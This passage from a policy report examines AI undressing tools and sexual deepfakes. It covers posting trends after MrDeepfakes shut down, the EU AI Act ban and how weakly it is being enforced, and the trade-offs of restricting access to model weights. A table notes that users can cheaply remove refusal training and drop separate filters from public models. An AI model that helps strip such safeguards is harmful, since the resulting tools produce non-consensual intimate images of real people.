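Other events could have contributed. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, and its boards may have recovered at different speeds. By around 19 May, overall posting had returned to its earlier trend, but posting on the request board stayed above its comparison. On Website A, activity began to diverge in mid-March, before the House vote and around a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act.

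New AI models are another possible cause. Alibaba had released Wan in February, and OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator in March. Better tools would increase interest in AI fakes without necessarily affecting other pornography, so the comparison sections couldn't correct for that.

People moving from MrDeepfakes probably can't explain the whole increase. The paper gives 48,734 posts for the forum over about seven years, an average of roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many posts a week. Unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier before it closed, many of the extra posts must have come from new demand or from people who had previously only watched.

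The study is decent evidence that the vote and the closure didn't reduce overall activity on these sites, but weaker evidence that they caused the increase. It can't show whether the 48-hour removal rule works, because the data end almost eight months before that rule took effect.

### The EU's ban on undressing tools

The European Union's ban targets the tools themselves. It has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement.

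The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers may not sell or offer such systems in the EU unless they include adequate safeguards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. 444.hu's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) quotes the law firm TaylorWessing, which thinks the ban could also cover ordinary image generators that lack adequate safeguards, if users could predictably get such images from them without major technical changes. The meaning of "adequate" isn't settled, because the European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

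That rule could prevent a wave, because the provider needs safeguards before it offers the tool. Seck and Maier (2026) point out in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that the EU's Digital Services Act already required very large platforms to assess the risks of new features before launching them. But that law deals with images only when people share them on a platform. The new ban also applies to tools whose users keep the results private.

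Enforcement of the EU ban on sexualized deepfakes has started slowly. The German think tank Agora found that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still online when the ban took effect. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico story, reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia hadn't appointed regulators and that eleven other countries had only temporary arrangements. Krone's *KI-Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the ten sites had about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Agora tested them with an AI-generated photograph, and none refused it.

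A count on the first day can't show whether the ban will work. Repeating Agora's test each month would show whether sites close or add safeguards. Researchers would also need to count visits to smaller and newly opened sites, since users may move to them.

### What still works once the weights are public

Most measures a provider can take stop working once anyone can download the model. O'Brien and colleagues call such restrictions "largely unenforceable" for downloadable models.

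| Measure | What it changes | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Number of users | Fails, because people can share copies |
| Usage caps and account bans | Attempts and users | Fail on private computers |
| Separate filters | Chance of success | Users can leave them out |
| Refusal training | Chance of success | Users can cheaply remove it |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from the model | Chance of success | Harder to undo, but not impossible |
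| Monitoring, updates and withdrawal | Time to correction | The developer can't see private use or force anyone to update |
| Image removal and criminal penalties | Harm after an image exists | Still work if someone finds the image or the offender |
| Software patches | Harm from attacks | Still work |

A developer can still give defenders a head start, but only before it publishes the weights.

### The case against delay

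Restrictions on access also block useful work. Bernardi and colleagues note that removing knowledge of viruses from a model might hinder a bioterrorist but could also hinder students and scientists working on diseases. Landolt and colleagues' game includes the developer's losses from delay but not the losses of everyone else who would have benefited, so a 24-week head start could be too long for society. Landolt and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that a developer will choose too short a head start because it loses by waiting.

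Early access also favours the defenders the developer selects. Mozilla had months to repair Firefox, but a volunteer who maintains a small program may get Mythos Preview on the same day as attackers. The game leaves out this inequality because it treats all defenders as one player. Bernardi and colleagues note that openly released models can spread decision-making power and limit the dominance of a few companies. Long restricted releases could instead concentrate power and strengthen that dominance.

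Finally, fewer users means less outside testing, so the provider may discover rare failures only after opening the model to everyone.
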